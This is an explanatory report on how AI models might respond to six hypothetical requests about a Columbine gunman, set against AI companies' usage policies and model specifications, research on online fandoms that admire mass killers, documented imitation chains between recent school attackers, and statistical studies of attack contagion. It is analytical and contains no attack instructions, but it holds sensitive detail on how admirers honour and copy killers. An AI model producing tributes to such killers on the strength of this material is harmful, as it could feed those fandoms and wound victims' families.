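# Depicting and glorifying real perpetrators of terrorist and mass-casualty attacks

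## Six requests about one real attack

A *perpetrator* here is anyone who carries out a terrorist attack, mass shooting or other attack meant to kill many people, whatever their motive. Historians and reporters reconstruct what perpetrators did, and novelists and film-makers imagine it. A much smaller number of people make tributes to perpetrators and share them in online communities that admire mass killers. Generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, can now make nearly all of this material, so the companies that develop them have to decide what a model should write, draw or voice when the killer is a real person.

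The attack on Columbine High School in Colorado shows the difficulty well, because people have made almost every kind of work about it. On 20 April 1999, two students shot dead twelve other students and a teacher, then killed themselves. Anne Marie Hochhalter, whom the gunmen left partially paralysed, died in February 2025. The Colorado Sun reported that the county coroner ruled her death a homicide because complications of the paralysis had contributed to it. Her death brought the toll to 14, excluding the gunmen.

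Suppose that an AI model receives six requests about this attack, each from a different user.

- (A) A student wants an account of how the attackers planned the attack and how the press misreported it.
- (B) A novelist wants a first-person chapter set inside one attacker's mind on the night before.
- (C) A user wants a story in which one of the attackers is the reader's boyfriend.
- (D) A user wants a poem for that attacker's birthday.
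- (E) A user wants a chatbot that speaks as him.
- (F) A user wants a short video clip of him dancing to music.

Of the six users, only the student and the novelist have told the model anything about themselves, and the model can't verify what they said.

### Depiction, glorification, tribute and emulation

Depiction is showing or describing an attacker or an attack, in fact or fiction, without presenting the violence as admirable. Glorification is presenting an attacker or an attack as justified, as an achievement or as something to emulate. The word has slightly different meanings in the rules of different platforms, legislatures and AI companies. A tribute is a work made to honour or celebrate a perpetrator, such as a poem, portrait, song or edited video. Emulation is copying an earlier attacker's dress, methods, symbols or act.

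These terms describe different kinds of things. Depiction and glorification concern how a work treats its subject, and two readers of the same page can disagree about which it is. Tribute also involves the maker's purpose, which may not appear on the page. Emulation is something a later person does rather than a property of a work, possibly after reading an account that glorified nothing.

All six requests share a subject, so it does not help to sort them. Genre helps little more. The novelist's chapter (B) and the boyfriend story (C) are both fiction, and a bereaved parent might write a poem about Columbine as readily as an admirer of the shooters. A chatbot that speaks as a dead man could be a history teacher's experiment or somebody's companion.

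Judging these requests by the amount of violence gives odd results, though it is probably the test most people would try first. The birthday poem (D) and the dancing clip (F) contain no violence. The novelist's chapter may contain a lot, because a man on the eve of a massacre could well be picturing it. The student's account includes thirteen murders. A filter that blocked only violent content would stop the student and the novelist and let the birthday poem through.

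The definitions do better than that, but they leave real arguments open in every case.

The poem could simply wish the attacker a happy birthday, without mentioning guns or a school, and read literally it might praise nothing he did. Still, the attack is the only reason a stranger would know the date. If a tribute is a work that honours a perpetrator, the poem seems to qualify. Whether it also glorifies him depends on whether celebrating him without mentioning the killings presents him as someone to admire for them. One can reasonably argue that it does, since he is famous for nothing else, but one can also argue that the definition of glorification requires more than an implication.

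The dancing clip raises the same difficulty and another one. People make silly videos of tyrants and criminals to mock them, but also of people they adore. The two kinds of video may look identical and differ only in the caption, the song or the account that posts them.

The novelist's chapter poses the opposite problem. The killer who narrates it presumably believes he is right, so a convincing chapter has to present his justification for mass murder in his own voice. Readers of the finished novel can see how the author treats that voice, including whether later chapters undercut it and who else gets to speak, but the model has only a request for one chapter.

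The boyfriend story could be a romance in which the killings are a sad secret, or it could follow a girl who slowly works out whom she is dating. Both fit the request. The chatbot (E) offers no finished work to judge in advance, because its output depends on what users later type. A character who begins by talking about homework may end by explaining why his victims deserved to die.

The student's request seems to be for the plainest depiction of the six, but it is also the most likely to yield something an imitator could use, because it asks how the attackers planned. A careless essay could help an imitator without admiring the attackers at all, while the poem could be full of admiration and contain nothing an imitator could use.

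### What changes when the killer is real

Novelists invent murderers all the time, and readers fall in love with some of them. The boyfriend in this story is a real attacker, so the story involves other real people. If he and his school were invented, most of the difficulty would go away, but not all of it, because a story can glorify massacre without naming anyone.

Unlike a killer invented for a novel, he has identifiable victims, many of them still alive, and bereaved families. Hochhalter lived for almost 26 years with what the gunmen did to her. She attended the vigil for the attack's 25th anniversary in April 2024, ten months before she died. Families of the dead still have to answer false stories about the attack. *Myths and Misinformation about Columbine*, a page on the memorial website for Daniel Mauser, one of the murdered students, corrects errors that still circulate online, some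 of them because groups find a particular version useful.

A work about a real attack can also get the history wrong, and a false account of Columbine spread almost at once. Within a couple of hours, before anyone had confirmed the gunmen's identities, students who had escaped were telling reporters that the attackers belonged to a bullied clique called the Trench Coat Mafia. Many reporters repeated the claim, according to *Columbine*, a retrospective by the Denver magazine 5280. The next day, The Denver Post linked the group to the occult and to Adolf Hitler, and The New York Times reported that investigators believed the killers were members, according to a 2019 article in The Columbian. The same article quotes the psychologist Peter Langman, who attributes the error to the size of the school. Among 2,000 students, many knew the two only as boys who sometimes wore trench coats, and assumed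 they were in the group. A group of that name did exist and feuded with some of the school's athletes, as G. Dwayne Fuselier points out in his list of myths about the attack, and this probably made the story easier to believe.

The journalist Dave Cullen, who wrote a book about the attack, summarized the standard account for WNYC Studios, in which two outcasts from the Trench Coat Mafia took revenge on the athletes who had bullied them for years. He said that all of it was wrong and that almost everyone still believed it thirteen years later. The Mauser page also corrects the standard account, but it describes the two as misfits, while Cullen says they had plenty of friends. A good answer to the student would have to report that disagreement.

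The first implication for the six requests concerns how much a model should say about planning. Cullen's view, in a New York Times retrospective quoted by Washington Monthly, is that Columbine was more a failed bombing than a successful shooting. This is perhaps the most important correction, and nobody can explain it without discussing what the attackers had planned. A model that refused to discuss the planning would leave the student with the myth. The correction surely needs far less detail than a set of instructions would.

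The false version also flatters the killers. It gives the murders a reason, that two tormented outcasts were striking back at their tormentors. A story that casts the attacker as a wounded, misunderstood boyfriend can imply that reason without making a case for it, and so can a birthday poem that pities him or a chatbot that complains of the bullying. An author can decide whether an invented character was bullied, but these killers were real, and a sympathetic work about them may depend on getting the record wrong.

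A real killer also has an existing audience. Admirers of the Columbine gunmen were gathering on internet message boards within months of the attack, and their successors now trade art, fiction and video about many killers. A new poem or clip about a real killer can therefore reach people who already want it, which is seldom true of a poem about an invented character.

He has imitators, too. The attacker who injured two students at Evergreen High School, also in Colorado, in September 2025 had appeared on social media in a shirt that resembled one worn by a Columbine gunman. He copied the gunman's dress and later the act, but this does not show that a poem or a video moved him to attack. How strictly to treat the last four requests should depend partly on the evidence about how much tributes contribute to attacks.

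### Rules for the user and rules for the model

AI companies publish two kinds of document that bear on such requests, and it is easy to confuse them.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out what people and businesses may do with its models. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to them, including people using the Claude app, businesses that build Claude into their products, and those products' users. An Anthropic team monitors for violations and can warn users, limit their access or cut them off. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, enforces its own policy in much the same way. It says it revokes access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence.

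A model specification is a company's published statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the company's version as a written set of rules, values and behavioural expectations. The specification contains general principles, firm prohibitions, defaults that users can change, and short sample exchanges that contrast a good reply with a bad one. Anthropic calls its counterpart a constitution and uses it in training. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes its specification up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour.

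A usage policy sets rules for the person asking, whereas a specification covers the reply. OpenAI has both. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use its services for terrorism or violence. Its *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model to create content praising extremist agendas that promote violence, but allows "critical, discouraging, or factual discussions" of them. The student's request clearly complies with both. A birthday poem for a school shooter is harder to judge, because the user is not obviously committing violence and the poem may not mention any agenda.

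In practice the two documents overlap. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers often build their usage policies into their models. For example, OpenAI removed from GPT-4's training data some material that violated its policies, then trained the model to refuse certain requests. A specification covers far more than safety. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow specifications, notes that OpenAI's covers behaviors ranging from avoiding extremist content to expressing empathy.

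### Making a work and hosting it

Social media companies have been writing rules about praise for killers for years, but they apply those rules to work that somebody else has already made. Their moderators can look at the finished clip together with its caption, the account's earlier posts and the replies, and can take it down later if they misjudged it. An AI company that borrowed these rules would have to apply them when a request arrives, before its model has made anything to look at, and usually without any sign of where the result will go.

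OpenAI acknowledges this limit, writing that its models rarely have full information about a user's situation, intent or "downstream use". When a business connects its own software to the model, OpenAI says, the model cannot detect whether there is a separate human user or what that person sees. The company adds that some violations of its usage policies, such as spam and scams, are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they concern what people do with content afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the six requests. A user could ask for a sober biography of one of the gunmen, then turn it into a tribute by posting it under an admiring caption on his birthday.

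The novelist's request could also be worded the same as an admirer's. The novelist might need a birthday poem for a chapter about a lonely girl who worships the killer, and might ask for it without mentioning the girl.

A model does have some advantages over a moderator. It has the request, and people often reveal there what they want. A user who asks for the attacker to look heroic has removed most of the doubt. The model can also change the work while producing it, by leaving out a method, giving the victims names and lives, or writing a boyfriend character whom the reader learns to fear. A moderator with a finished video mostly has to choose between leaving it up, limiting its reach and removing it. The company that runs the model has more information than the model does, since it may monitor many conversations and notice an account that asks only for poems to killers.

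It is debatable whether making such material is more serious than hosting it. Making it may be more serious because the model composes the praise, while a platform only carries it. But a poem that one person reads privately doesn't reach bereaved families or a crowd of admirers unless that person posts it, and many never will. The chatbot complicates the comparison further, because a company that lets users publish characters for one another both hosts the imitation of the killer and generates every line it speaks.

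## Online communities that admire mass killers

Killers had admirers before the internet. Ted Bundy, an American serial killer, received love letters, and groupies attended his trials. After Columbine, young girls sent the mother of one of the dead gunmen love letters meant for him, as Smith, Cadenhead and Broekaert recount in *True Crime Community* (2026), an article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

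In 1999, people who admired killers could find one another on message boards, and they had plenty of material on the Columbine case to study. The gunmen had left writings, photographs and home videos, and fans could also read the police reports. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), in *The True Crime Community (TCC)*, partly attributes the attack's near-mythical standing among today's fans to the amount of this material. The early fans became known as Columbiners, and admirers of later killers followed their pattern.

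The True Crime Community (TCC), an online fandom centred on mass killers, grew out of this. It has no single website or leader. Smith and his co-authors say it emerged in the late 2010s, as more young people joined social media, but the name is older. They cite a Utah State University study from May 2015 with the name in its title, and the online encyclopaedia Know Your Meme has an entry called *True Crime Community* from February 2016. That entry covers serial killers as well as mass murderers. The fandom may therefore have existed already and mainly changed in the late 2010s. Between about 2018 and 2020, a wider set of online communities took shape that glorified violence and deliberately broke social norms, and the TCC became part of it.

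The fandom has also moved between platforms. Tumblr, a blogging site, was long one of its main platforms. In January 2026 members complained that Tumblr was blocking their search terms and removing their posts, and by March the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism was describing TikTok as a new hub (*TikTok Serving as a Refuge for a Fandom*, 2026).

The name causes confusion because millions of people enjoy true-crime podcasts and have no part in the fandom around killers. ADL treats the two groups as separate. *Memetic violence* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, reserves the term for people who obsess over high-profile killers. Smith and colleagues count the ordinary audience as the community's outermost layer, so someone who "followed true crime" could be a member under their definition but not under the other two.

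### Three tiers and the people in them

Smith and colleagues divide the community into tiers. In the outermost tier, people write case analyses, compile timelines and reconstruct how offenders planned their crimes. Some repost court documents or crime-scene photographs, and occasionally a manifesto. They do it out of curiosity, for entertainment or in the hope of solving a case. The student who asks how the Columbine gunmen planned their attack wants material that this audience regularly produces.

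In the fandom proper, interest in the crime becomes attachment to the killer. Researchers call this attachment parasocial, meaning one-sided, like a fan's feeling of friendship with a singer. Members recast killers as tragic figures, misunderstood antiheroes or objects of romance. They draw portraits, write fan fiction and make "edits", short videos that usually set pictures of a killer to music. Some dress like the killers, write to them in prison or circulate their diaries. Members also invent details about them, such as character traits, relationships with other killers and more sympathetic motives. The boyfriend story, the birthday poem and the dancing clip would all fit in this tier. It produces most of the content that outsiders see, and little of that content contains a threat.

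The violent sub-groups are much smaller and mostly meet in private or invitation-only chats. Their members share footage of real killings, mock people who talk about attacking by calling them pretenders, and in some cases urge them to go through with it. The 17-year-old who attacked Perry High School in Iowa in January 2024 belonged to a chatroom about school shootings, which someone had reported to the police before the attack. Smith and colleagues have seen these groups dismiss real attacks because too few people died or the attacker seemed too theatrical, and they argue that this contempt pushes the next attacker towards a deadlier attack. Outsiders can see very little of these chats, so Smith and colleagues have less evidence for this part of their account than for their description of the public fandom.

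The article has a fourth tier for the very few who attack.

People can drift from one tier to another without deciding to. In CBS News' *Five takeaways from 60 Minutes investigation into an online community*, Katherine Keneally, who directs threat prevention at ISD, said it usually starts when a child looks at something about school shootings and the platform's algorithm supplies more of the same. Some then stay for the friendships. Members recognise one another's usernames and earn reputations for the most thorough research or the most striking edits, and many have few friends elsewhere. A minority look for the violent groups once the ordinary fandom no longer shocks them.

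Smith and colleagues write that, in the vast majority of cases, an interest in true crime doesn't lead to extremism. Allizandra Herberhold, a social worker who has studied the True Crime Community undercover and helped 18 young people leave it, told CBS that most members grow out of it.

Material moves between the public fandom and the violent groups more easily than members do. Fans often share material from the violent groups, so the same edit may appear on a teenager's page as a sign of affection and in a private chat as encouragement to commit violence. A request to a model for such an edit is therefore weak evidence of which group the user belongs to.

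In *The 'True Crime Community Stoplight Model'*, Herberhold (2026) sorts members of these communities by their attitude to violence. "Romanticizers" feel love or desire for a killer but don't want anyone to attack, and they often write in their profiles that they do not condone what the killer did. "Idolizers" approve of the killings, often say so in their profiles, and imitate the killer's look and manner, but lack the capability to attack. "Identifiers" feel inspired to attack and think they are capable of it.

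The disclaimer is probably sincere in many cases, but it is a poor test of what someone is making. A user who tells a model that they condemn the Columbine murders may mean it and still want a tribute to one of the murderers. After an attacker murdered eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, romanticizers made videos of her with light-hearted music, and commenters called her cute.

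Most members of the TCC never attack anyone. Keneally estimates it has thousands of members, while ADL has identified 56 perpetrators and alleged perpetrators worldwide since early 2024, including people arrested before they could act. Many members speak out against violence. According to ISD, some beg others not to attack, partly on moral grounds and partly because they fear an attack would bring bans and police attention on everyone. Herberhold considers many members a greater danger to themselves than to others, since they report self-harm, eating disorders and suicide attempts.

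Members of these communities are also very young. When Smith and colleagues monitored Tumblr in November and December 2025, most of the users who introduced themselves to the community gave an age under 18, and many said they were between 13 and 16. ADL's analysts have found active users younger than 14. The attackers are a little older. Smith and colleagues recorded a median age of 17 among perpetrators and would-be perpetrators, and ADL's list includes attackers in their early twenties. An AI company should therefore expect that a user who requests a poem for a killer's birthday may well be a child, and is more likely to be lonely than dangerous.

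### How members show admiration

Some of the most affectionate material contains no violence. Admirers of the man who murdered twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012 share clips of him playing an arcade dancing game and pictures of hamsters, his favourite animal. ADL explains that fans find such mundane details relatable and humanizing. ISD's analysts say that fans often value a killer's journals, family photographs and details of his clothes at least as much as footage of his attack.

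A biographer may need the same details. In a chapter about a mass murderer's isolation, for example, the hours he spent on a dancing game can help readers understand how he lived. The hamster picture offers no such context. Someone who asks a model only for a killer's pets, favourite songs and birthday is asking for what the fandom collects, although a quiz-writer or a curious teenager might ask for it too.

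Fans also copy killers' clothing and poses. In December 2024, the attacker at Abundant Life Christian School in Madison, Wisconsin, posted a photograph from a school bathroom minutes before she opened fire. In November 2025, a 17-year-old accused of bombing a school in Jakarta posted a video from a school bathroom with the same hand gesture as in her photograph. He also carried replica guns marked with references to Columbine, the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and other attacks.

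ISD calls this process memetic because an attacker takes a recognisable element from an earlier attack, changes it and adds something new, as people do with memes. The result may be significant only to fans of the attackers, so a model asked to depict a teenager in a certain shirt and pose might treat the request as an ordinary portrait. It can also mistake an innocent request for a reference to an attack. The Madison attacker wore the shirt of a band that the Columbine gunmen had liked, but many of the band's fans just like the music.

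Extremist symbols are also hard to interpret. Members use slogans and emblems from racist attacks as signs of belonging, and ADL finds that these often lose their original political meaning and show only that a person knows the attacks. In some cases, though, the symbols appear to reflect racist beliefs. The 15-year-old who killed a ten-year-old boy at a school near Moscow in December 2025 had marked his helmet with neo-Nazi slogans and references to earlier attacks. He appears to have chosen the boy because of his Tajik background, and Smith and colleagues judge that the attacker's manifesto clearly sets out a white supremacist worldview.

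Fans often admire killers whose causes contradict each other. ADL found an account devoted both to the white supremacist who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway and to the Islamist who murdered 49 people at a gay nightclub in Orlando in 2016. The attacker at Annunciation Catholic Church and its school in Minneapolis in August 2025 had marked his weapons with references to school shooters, the Christchurch attacker and one of the September 11 hijackers. These killers share no political programme, so their admirers seem to be praising the mass murder itself.

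A rule against praising extremist agendas would fit such material badly, because a collage of a racist, an Islamist and a school shooter with no politics promotes no identifiable agenda.

### Nihilistic violence and saint veneration

Researchers commonly classify TCC-linked attacks as nihilistic violence, meaning violence without a clear ideological aim, often driven by hatred of people in general and a wish for notoriety. The FBI, by contrast, applies the term "nihilistic violent extremists" to people who commit crimes to further political, social or religious goals that derive from hatred of society and a desire for its collapse. Smith and colleagues object that this definition would also cover jihadists and white supremacists who want society to collapse so that they can build another. They consider the category useful only if it is limited to people whose main motive is not ideology.

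Anyone judging a tribute to a mass killer needs to consider whether it comes from an older, more political tradition, whose works can look the same. Saint veneration is the far-right practice of honouring racist attackers as martyrs or saints. Graham Macklin, a historian of the far right, describes it in *Saints Culture*, excerpted on the website dokmz. Its followers keep a calendar to mark the killers' names and birthdays and the dates of their attacks. Many of these "martyrs" surrendered to the police and went to prison rather than dying, and Macklin points out that the suffering sometimes fell on their victims instead.

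The people who make these tributes openly want readers to commit more murders, which they present as the defence of a race under threat. They believe the killings will bring down liberal democracy and lead to a white ethnostate. They rank attackers by the number of people they killed and invite newcomers to beat the score.

A birthday poem from this milieu is propaganda, and its writer would probably say so. A 14-year-old romanticizer could write the same poem, word for word, as a love letter if it didn't mention race or murder. The milieu's vocabulary doesn't reliably separate the two either, because TCC members have borrowed it. For example, the attacker at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, in January 2025 called the Madison attacker a saint in his diary.

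### From Madison to Nashville to Evergreen

On 16 December 2024, a 15-year-old girl shot dead a fellow student and a teacher at her school in Madison, wounded six other people and killed herself. She had been interested in mass killers for years. The manifesto attributed to her contained pictures and short profiles of the people who had attacked a school in Jokela, Finland, in 2007, a college in Kerch, Crimea, in 2018, and a tea garden near a mosque in Turkey in August 2024. The ADL reports that she had joined a Telegram chat created by the Turkish attacker and wrote that his attack had inspired hers.

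The Nashville attacker, a 17-year-old boy, had encountered her online before her attack. He was delighted that one of her accounts followed his. When she posted the bathroom photograph, an account connected to him replied that she should livestream.

Within hours of the shooting, people were collecting her posts and pictures, and some built websites to preserve them. ISD's analysts think she became so famous in the fandom because she had belonged to it. Members already knew her, and she had left a lot of material for them to examine. The boy posted a video celebrating her a few days before his own attack. On 22 January 2025, a little over five weeks after hers, he killed one student at his school, wounded another and killed himself. In his writings, he credited her as an inspiration, referred to dozens of other killers and encouraged readers to follow him.

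In the weeks between those two shootings, the third attacker, a 16-year-old boy, joined a website for footage of real deaths where both earlier attackers had been active. His TikTok profile picture was an altered image of the man who carried out the 2014 attack in Isla Vista, California, according to CNA (2026), a US research organisation. He posted a photograph of the Madison attacker, and other users encouraged him in the comments to be a "hero", meaning that he should attack too. Days before his attack, he posted a video of himself wearing his copy of the Columbine gunman's shirt and posing much as she had. On 10 September 2025 he critically wounded two students at Evergreen High School and then killed himself.

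The evidence of influence is stronger for the Nashville attack than for Evergreen. The Madison and Nashville attackers were in contact before the Madison attack, a tribute appeared between the two attacks, and the Nashville attacker said the Madison attacker had inspired him. The Evergreen attacker left no manifesto, and the evidence consists of what he posted, where he spent time and what strangers wrote to him. This is enough to establish that he admired and copied the Madison attacker, but not that he wouldn't have attacked without her example.

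Other attackers have drawn on her as well. The Minneapolis attacker wrote her name on a weapon, and the Jakarta video imitated hers.

### Why the counts differ

Three published counts cover roughly the same period.

| Count | Period | Attacks | Foiled plots | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 12 | 9 | 15 of 21 in the United States |
| ISD | January 2024 to April 2026 | 9 | 16 | Not broken down |
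| ADL | Early 2024 to June 2026 | 23 | 21 | 25 of 44 in the United States |

ADL appears to have found more than twice as many attacks as ISD, perhaps mostly because ADL counts cases worldwide. ISD has been building a database of cases in the United States, and its original tally in October 2025 covered only those. ADL's American cases come to 10 attacks and 15 plots, close to ISD's 9 and 16.

The organisations also define a "linked" attack differently. ISD nearly always relied on posts about mass killers that the suspect had made or shared before the attack or arrest, and in several cases it found the suspect's accounts in TCC spaces. For one plot in California, it had to rely on what the police and the press said.

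ADL's list leaves out the two people who attacked a mosque in San Diego in May 2026. They seem to have engaged with TCC content and knew its culture, but they did not identify as members. The list does include the boy near Moscow, because he had reportedly glorified other mass attacks. It is hard to tell from these two decisions what ADL requires for inclusion.

Smith and colleagues look for references to well-known killers in a manifesto, messages in TCC spaces, and imitation of clothing, symbols or inscriptions on weapons. Imitation is the loosest of these criteria, because people copied Columbine before the TCC existed and can still do so after watching a documentary. Smith and colleagues still consider their total a minimum, because police and reporters seldom use the community's name and many investigations are closed to outsiders. Indonesian police said that in 2025 they had dealt with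 68 children exposed to violent extremism through the TCC, but Smith and colleagues found no details of individual cases and counted none of them. If all 68 had qualified, the total would have more than quadrupled.

Later figures are higher. Keneally told CBS in November 2026 that her team had identified 12 attacks by TCC members in the United States in three years, seven of them school shootings. Christian Warrior Training's *Could We Be Facing a Mass Shooter Attack Every Week?* (2026), a blog post for church security teams, relays a steeper rise from the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online extremism: 13 attacks and attempts in 2024, and 30 in 2026 by mid-October. The blog's figures are second-hand and deserve caution. Investigators also now know to look for signs of the TCC, which would raise the numbers even if nothing else had changed.

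### Attacks in 2026

Experts differ over whether the Tumbler Ridge attack was linked to the TCC. Herberhold thinks the attacker was "likely" a member, based on the attacker's online history and preoccupation with mass violence. However, ISD reported two months after the attack that it had identified no TCC-linked attack so far that year.

In April, on the anniversary of the Columbine school shooting, a man killed one person and injured 13 at the pyramids of Teotihuacán in Mexico. He was carrying an AI-generated picture of himself with the two Columbine gunmen. School attacks followed in Schongau, Germany, in July and in Fagersta, Sweden, in August.

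An 18-year-old student is suspected of attacking people with a sword at his school in Fagersta, Sweden, on 21 August. The attack killed a 17-year-old girl and injured three boys, two of them seriously, according to *School attack in Sweden* (Apelblat, 2026). Investigators were examining a month-old TikTok account that contained videos about the 2011 attacks in Norway and two attacks in Sweden, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In one of the Swedish attacks, in Trollhättan in 2015, a masked man with a sword killed a teaching assistant and two boys at a school. *Tiktokkonto kopplas till Fagerstadådet*, an article in the left-wing Swedish newspaper Flamman, describes both praise for mass murderers and far-right material on the account.

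After a teenage girl was killed in Sweden, a police source told Reuters that investigators were looking into whether the suspect had taken part in online communities that promote school violence (*Swedish police probe online networks after teenage girl killed*, 2026). *No More Edits* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, later discussed the case alongside the Scandinavian TCC.

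Police also detained a 16-year-old boy on suspicion of helping the suspect. Online traces led them to a 15-year-old girl who had been in contact with him and whom they suspect of planning a murder herself, according to 8 Sidor's *Flicka kan ha planerat mord* (2026). She denies it. By 22 September, the suspect faced two further allegations of attempted murder and could go on trial later in the autumn, 8 Sidor's *Han är misstänkt för fler brott* (2026) reported.

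## Whether tributes lead to attacks, and whom else they harm

An AI company that wants its model to refuse to write the birthday poem for a Columbine gunman could cite the risk of further attacks. That argument needs four premises.

1. Some attackers study and admire earlier ones.
2. When other people celebrate an attacker, a further attack becomes more likely.
3. A tribute from an AI model adds to that effect.
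4. Refusing to make the tribute costs little of value.

A boy who admires the Columbine gunmen might attack his school for reasons unrelated to any poem. Even if fan poems do harm in general, one more might make no difference to a fandom that already has plenty. Later sections cover how generative AI has changed the supply of this material, which affects whether a model's tribute adds anything, and how many novelists and students a cautious model would turn away, which affects how much harm refusing does. Research on mass killers bears on the other two premises and supports the claim about admiration far better than the claim about celebration.

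### Attackers and their role models

The Sandy Hook attacker took inspiration from the Columbine attack and the 2007 Virginia Tech attack, according to The Trace (2023), a news organisation that covers gun violence. Earlier mass murders also influenced the man who killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. In Indiana, an 18-year-old planned an attack on her school that she called "Parkland part two", after the 2018 attack on a high school in Parkland, Florida. Safe Schools for Alex, a school safety organisation, describes her as obsessed with the Parkland attacker. Someone reported her through an anonymous tip line before she could act.

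Imitation of this kind is older than the online fandom. Pacific Standard, in *Does the Media Cause Mass Shootings?*, describes a 1999 analysis of massacres in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between 1987 and 1996, whose perpetrators seemed to have influenced one another across continents and over many years. Attackers with a political cause also have role models. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, concluded from the communications of later lone attackers that the 2018 murder of 11 worshippers in Pittsburgh had influenced subsequent offenders.

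Imitators often attack long after the person they copy. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) summarizes a study of mass shooters who copied a particular predecessor. Nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. Because the study covered shooters who had a role model, it doesn't show how common imitators are.

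An imitator who attacks eight years after the original attack may have followed the news at the time and dwelt on it ever since. He may also have discovered the killer long after the coverage ended, through fan art, a documentary or a library book.

The American Psychological Association believes many mass shooters want fame. The National Center for Health Research says in *Does Media Coverage Inspire Copy Cat Mass Shootings?* that imitators typically try to kill more people than their predecessors did. ISD's analysts think some recent attackers from the True Crime Community specifically wanted status within the fandom.

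It is harder to say what the admiration contributes. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) discusses a different crime, the killing of children by mothers with psychosis, but its reasoning is useful here. It draws on the criminologist Ray Surette's finding that offenders get methods from the media more than they get motives. If the same is true of mass killers, an admirer of the Columbine gunmen might have attacked even without their example, but not dressed like them.

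Mohiyeddini also warns against treating a resemblance between two crimes as proof of influence. At a Texas murder trial in 2002, the prosecution suggested that a mother who had drowned her five children had copied an episode of a television drama. The episode did not exist, and an appeals court overturned her conviction in 2005. Many of the attackers above named their models, which is much better evidence of influence.

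### Estimating contagion from dates

Most of the statistical research is about contagion, in which one attack makes another more likely soon afterwards. The second attacker need not admire the first or copy anything about him. Researchers usually look for contagion with a self-exciting model, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, the expected number of attacks on any day is a baseline plus a boost from each recent attack. The boost is largest the day after the attack and then fades.

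Suppose a country would have an attack every 20 days without any contagion, which is a 5% chance per day, and each attack triggers 0.3 further attacks on average, after an average delay of 13 days. On the day after an attack, the chance of another rises to about 7.2%. It falls to about 5.8% after two weeks and is almost back to 5% after two months. The daily increases add up to 0.3 attacks, so ten attacks directly trigger about three more. Those three trigger about one more between them, and so on, for a total of about 14 attacks, including the original ten.

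Researchers fit the model by finding the baseline, boost and rate of fading that make the actual dates most probable. They then check whether it fits significantly better than a model with no boost.

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, were the first to do this for mass killings. They used 176 cases in the United States between 2006 and 2013 in which someone shot dead at least four people. Each killing seemed to trigger 0.30 more (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). Across 188 school shootings between 1998 and 2013, each seemed to trigger 0.22 more (0.10 to 0.42). The increase in risk lasted about 13 days on average in both sets.

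Towers and her colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings that killed three people or fewer. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Shootings and Mass Murders Seem to Be Contagious*, Towers suggested that these shootings are so common that they rarely get beyond the local news, so too few potential attackers hear of them. The numbers support this only weakly, because the contagion estimate for the smaller shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for the mass killings, though much less certain.

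Dates alone can't show why attacks cluster. The criminologist James Alan Fox told The Trace that economic conditions could influence shootings, and that school shootings happen only when school is in session. Mass shootings in the United States peaked in midsummer between 2014 and 2021, according to *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide*. Towers and colleagues let their baseline follow a running average and adjusted it for any weekly or seasonal patterns they found. This accounts for slow or regular changes, but a short-lived shared cause would still look like contagion. They acknowledged that they had tested only for patterns in timing and had not measured media attention.

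### Failed replications and conflicting databases

Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, used the same database but found no short-term contagion. They compared the dates of 232 mass killings, including those without guns, with 500 simulations with random dates. They left open the possibility of copying over longer periods.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* that this test was too insensitive. Lankford and Tomek had counted how many killings fell within 14 days of the previous one. The contagion model predicts more killings than chance would in the first few days but fewer after about a week, so it puts about 71% of them in that window, compared with about 69% for random dates. A sample of 232 killings is too small to reliably detect that difference. The reply seems right about the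 test, so the null result is weak evidence against contagion. But a shared cause could also produce the extra killings in the first few days.

Other researchers have also found no evidence of contagion. King and Jacobson, in *Random Acts of Violence?*, examined 323 mass killings between January 2006 and October 2016 and found them spread evenly over time. Within categories such as family killings and public killings, the dates seemed to be "memoryless", meaning that the time since the last killing did not help predict when the next would come. King told the University of Illinois that the overall rate had stayed steady even as people became more aware of such killings.

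Many of the killings in these studies have little to do with fans of mass killers. A man who murders his family at home counts as a mass killer, but he seldom gets national news coverage, let alone fans.

The choice of database makes a large difference to the results. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, applied a more flexible self-exciting model to four American databases. In this model, the data determine how quickly the increased risk of another shooting fades.

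| Database | Minimum number of victims | Shootings | Further shootings triggered by each | Share of those within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 3 shot | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford | 3 shot | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive | 4 shot | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones | 3 killed | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

The magazine Mother Jones applies the strictest criteria, so its list probably comes closest to the attacks that interest fans. The two-week effect almost disappears in that list, but it is also the smallest list and the one the model fitted worst. Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant baseline from 1999 to 2020, although 40% of the shootings on the list happened in the last five years of that period. That assumption tends to make a long-term rise look like contagion, so even 0.46 may be too high.

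### News coverage and fan tributes

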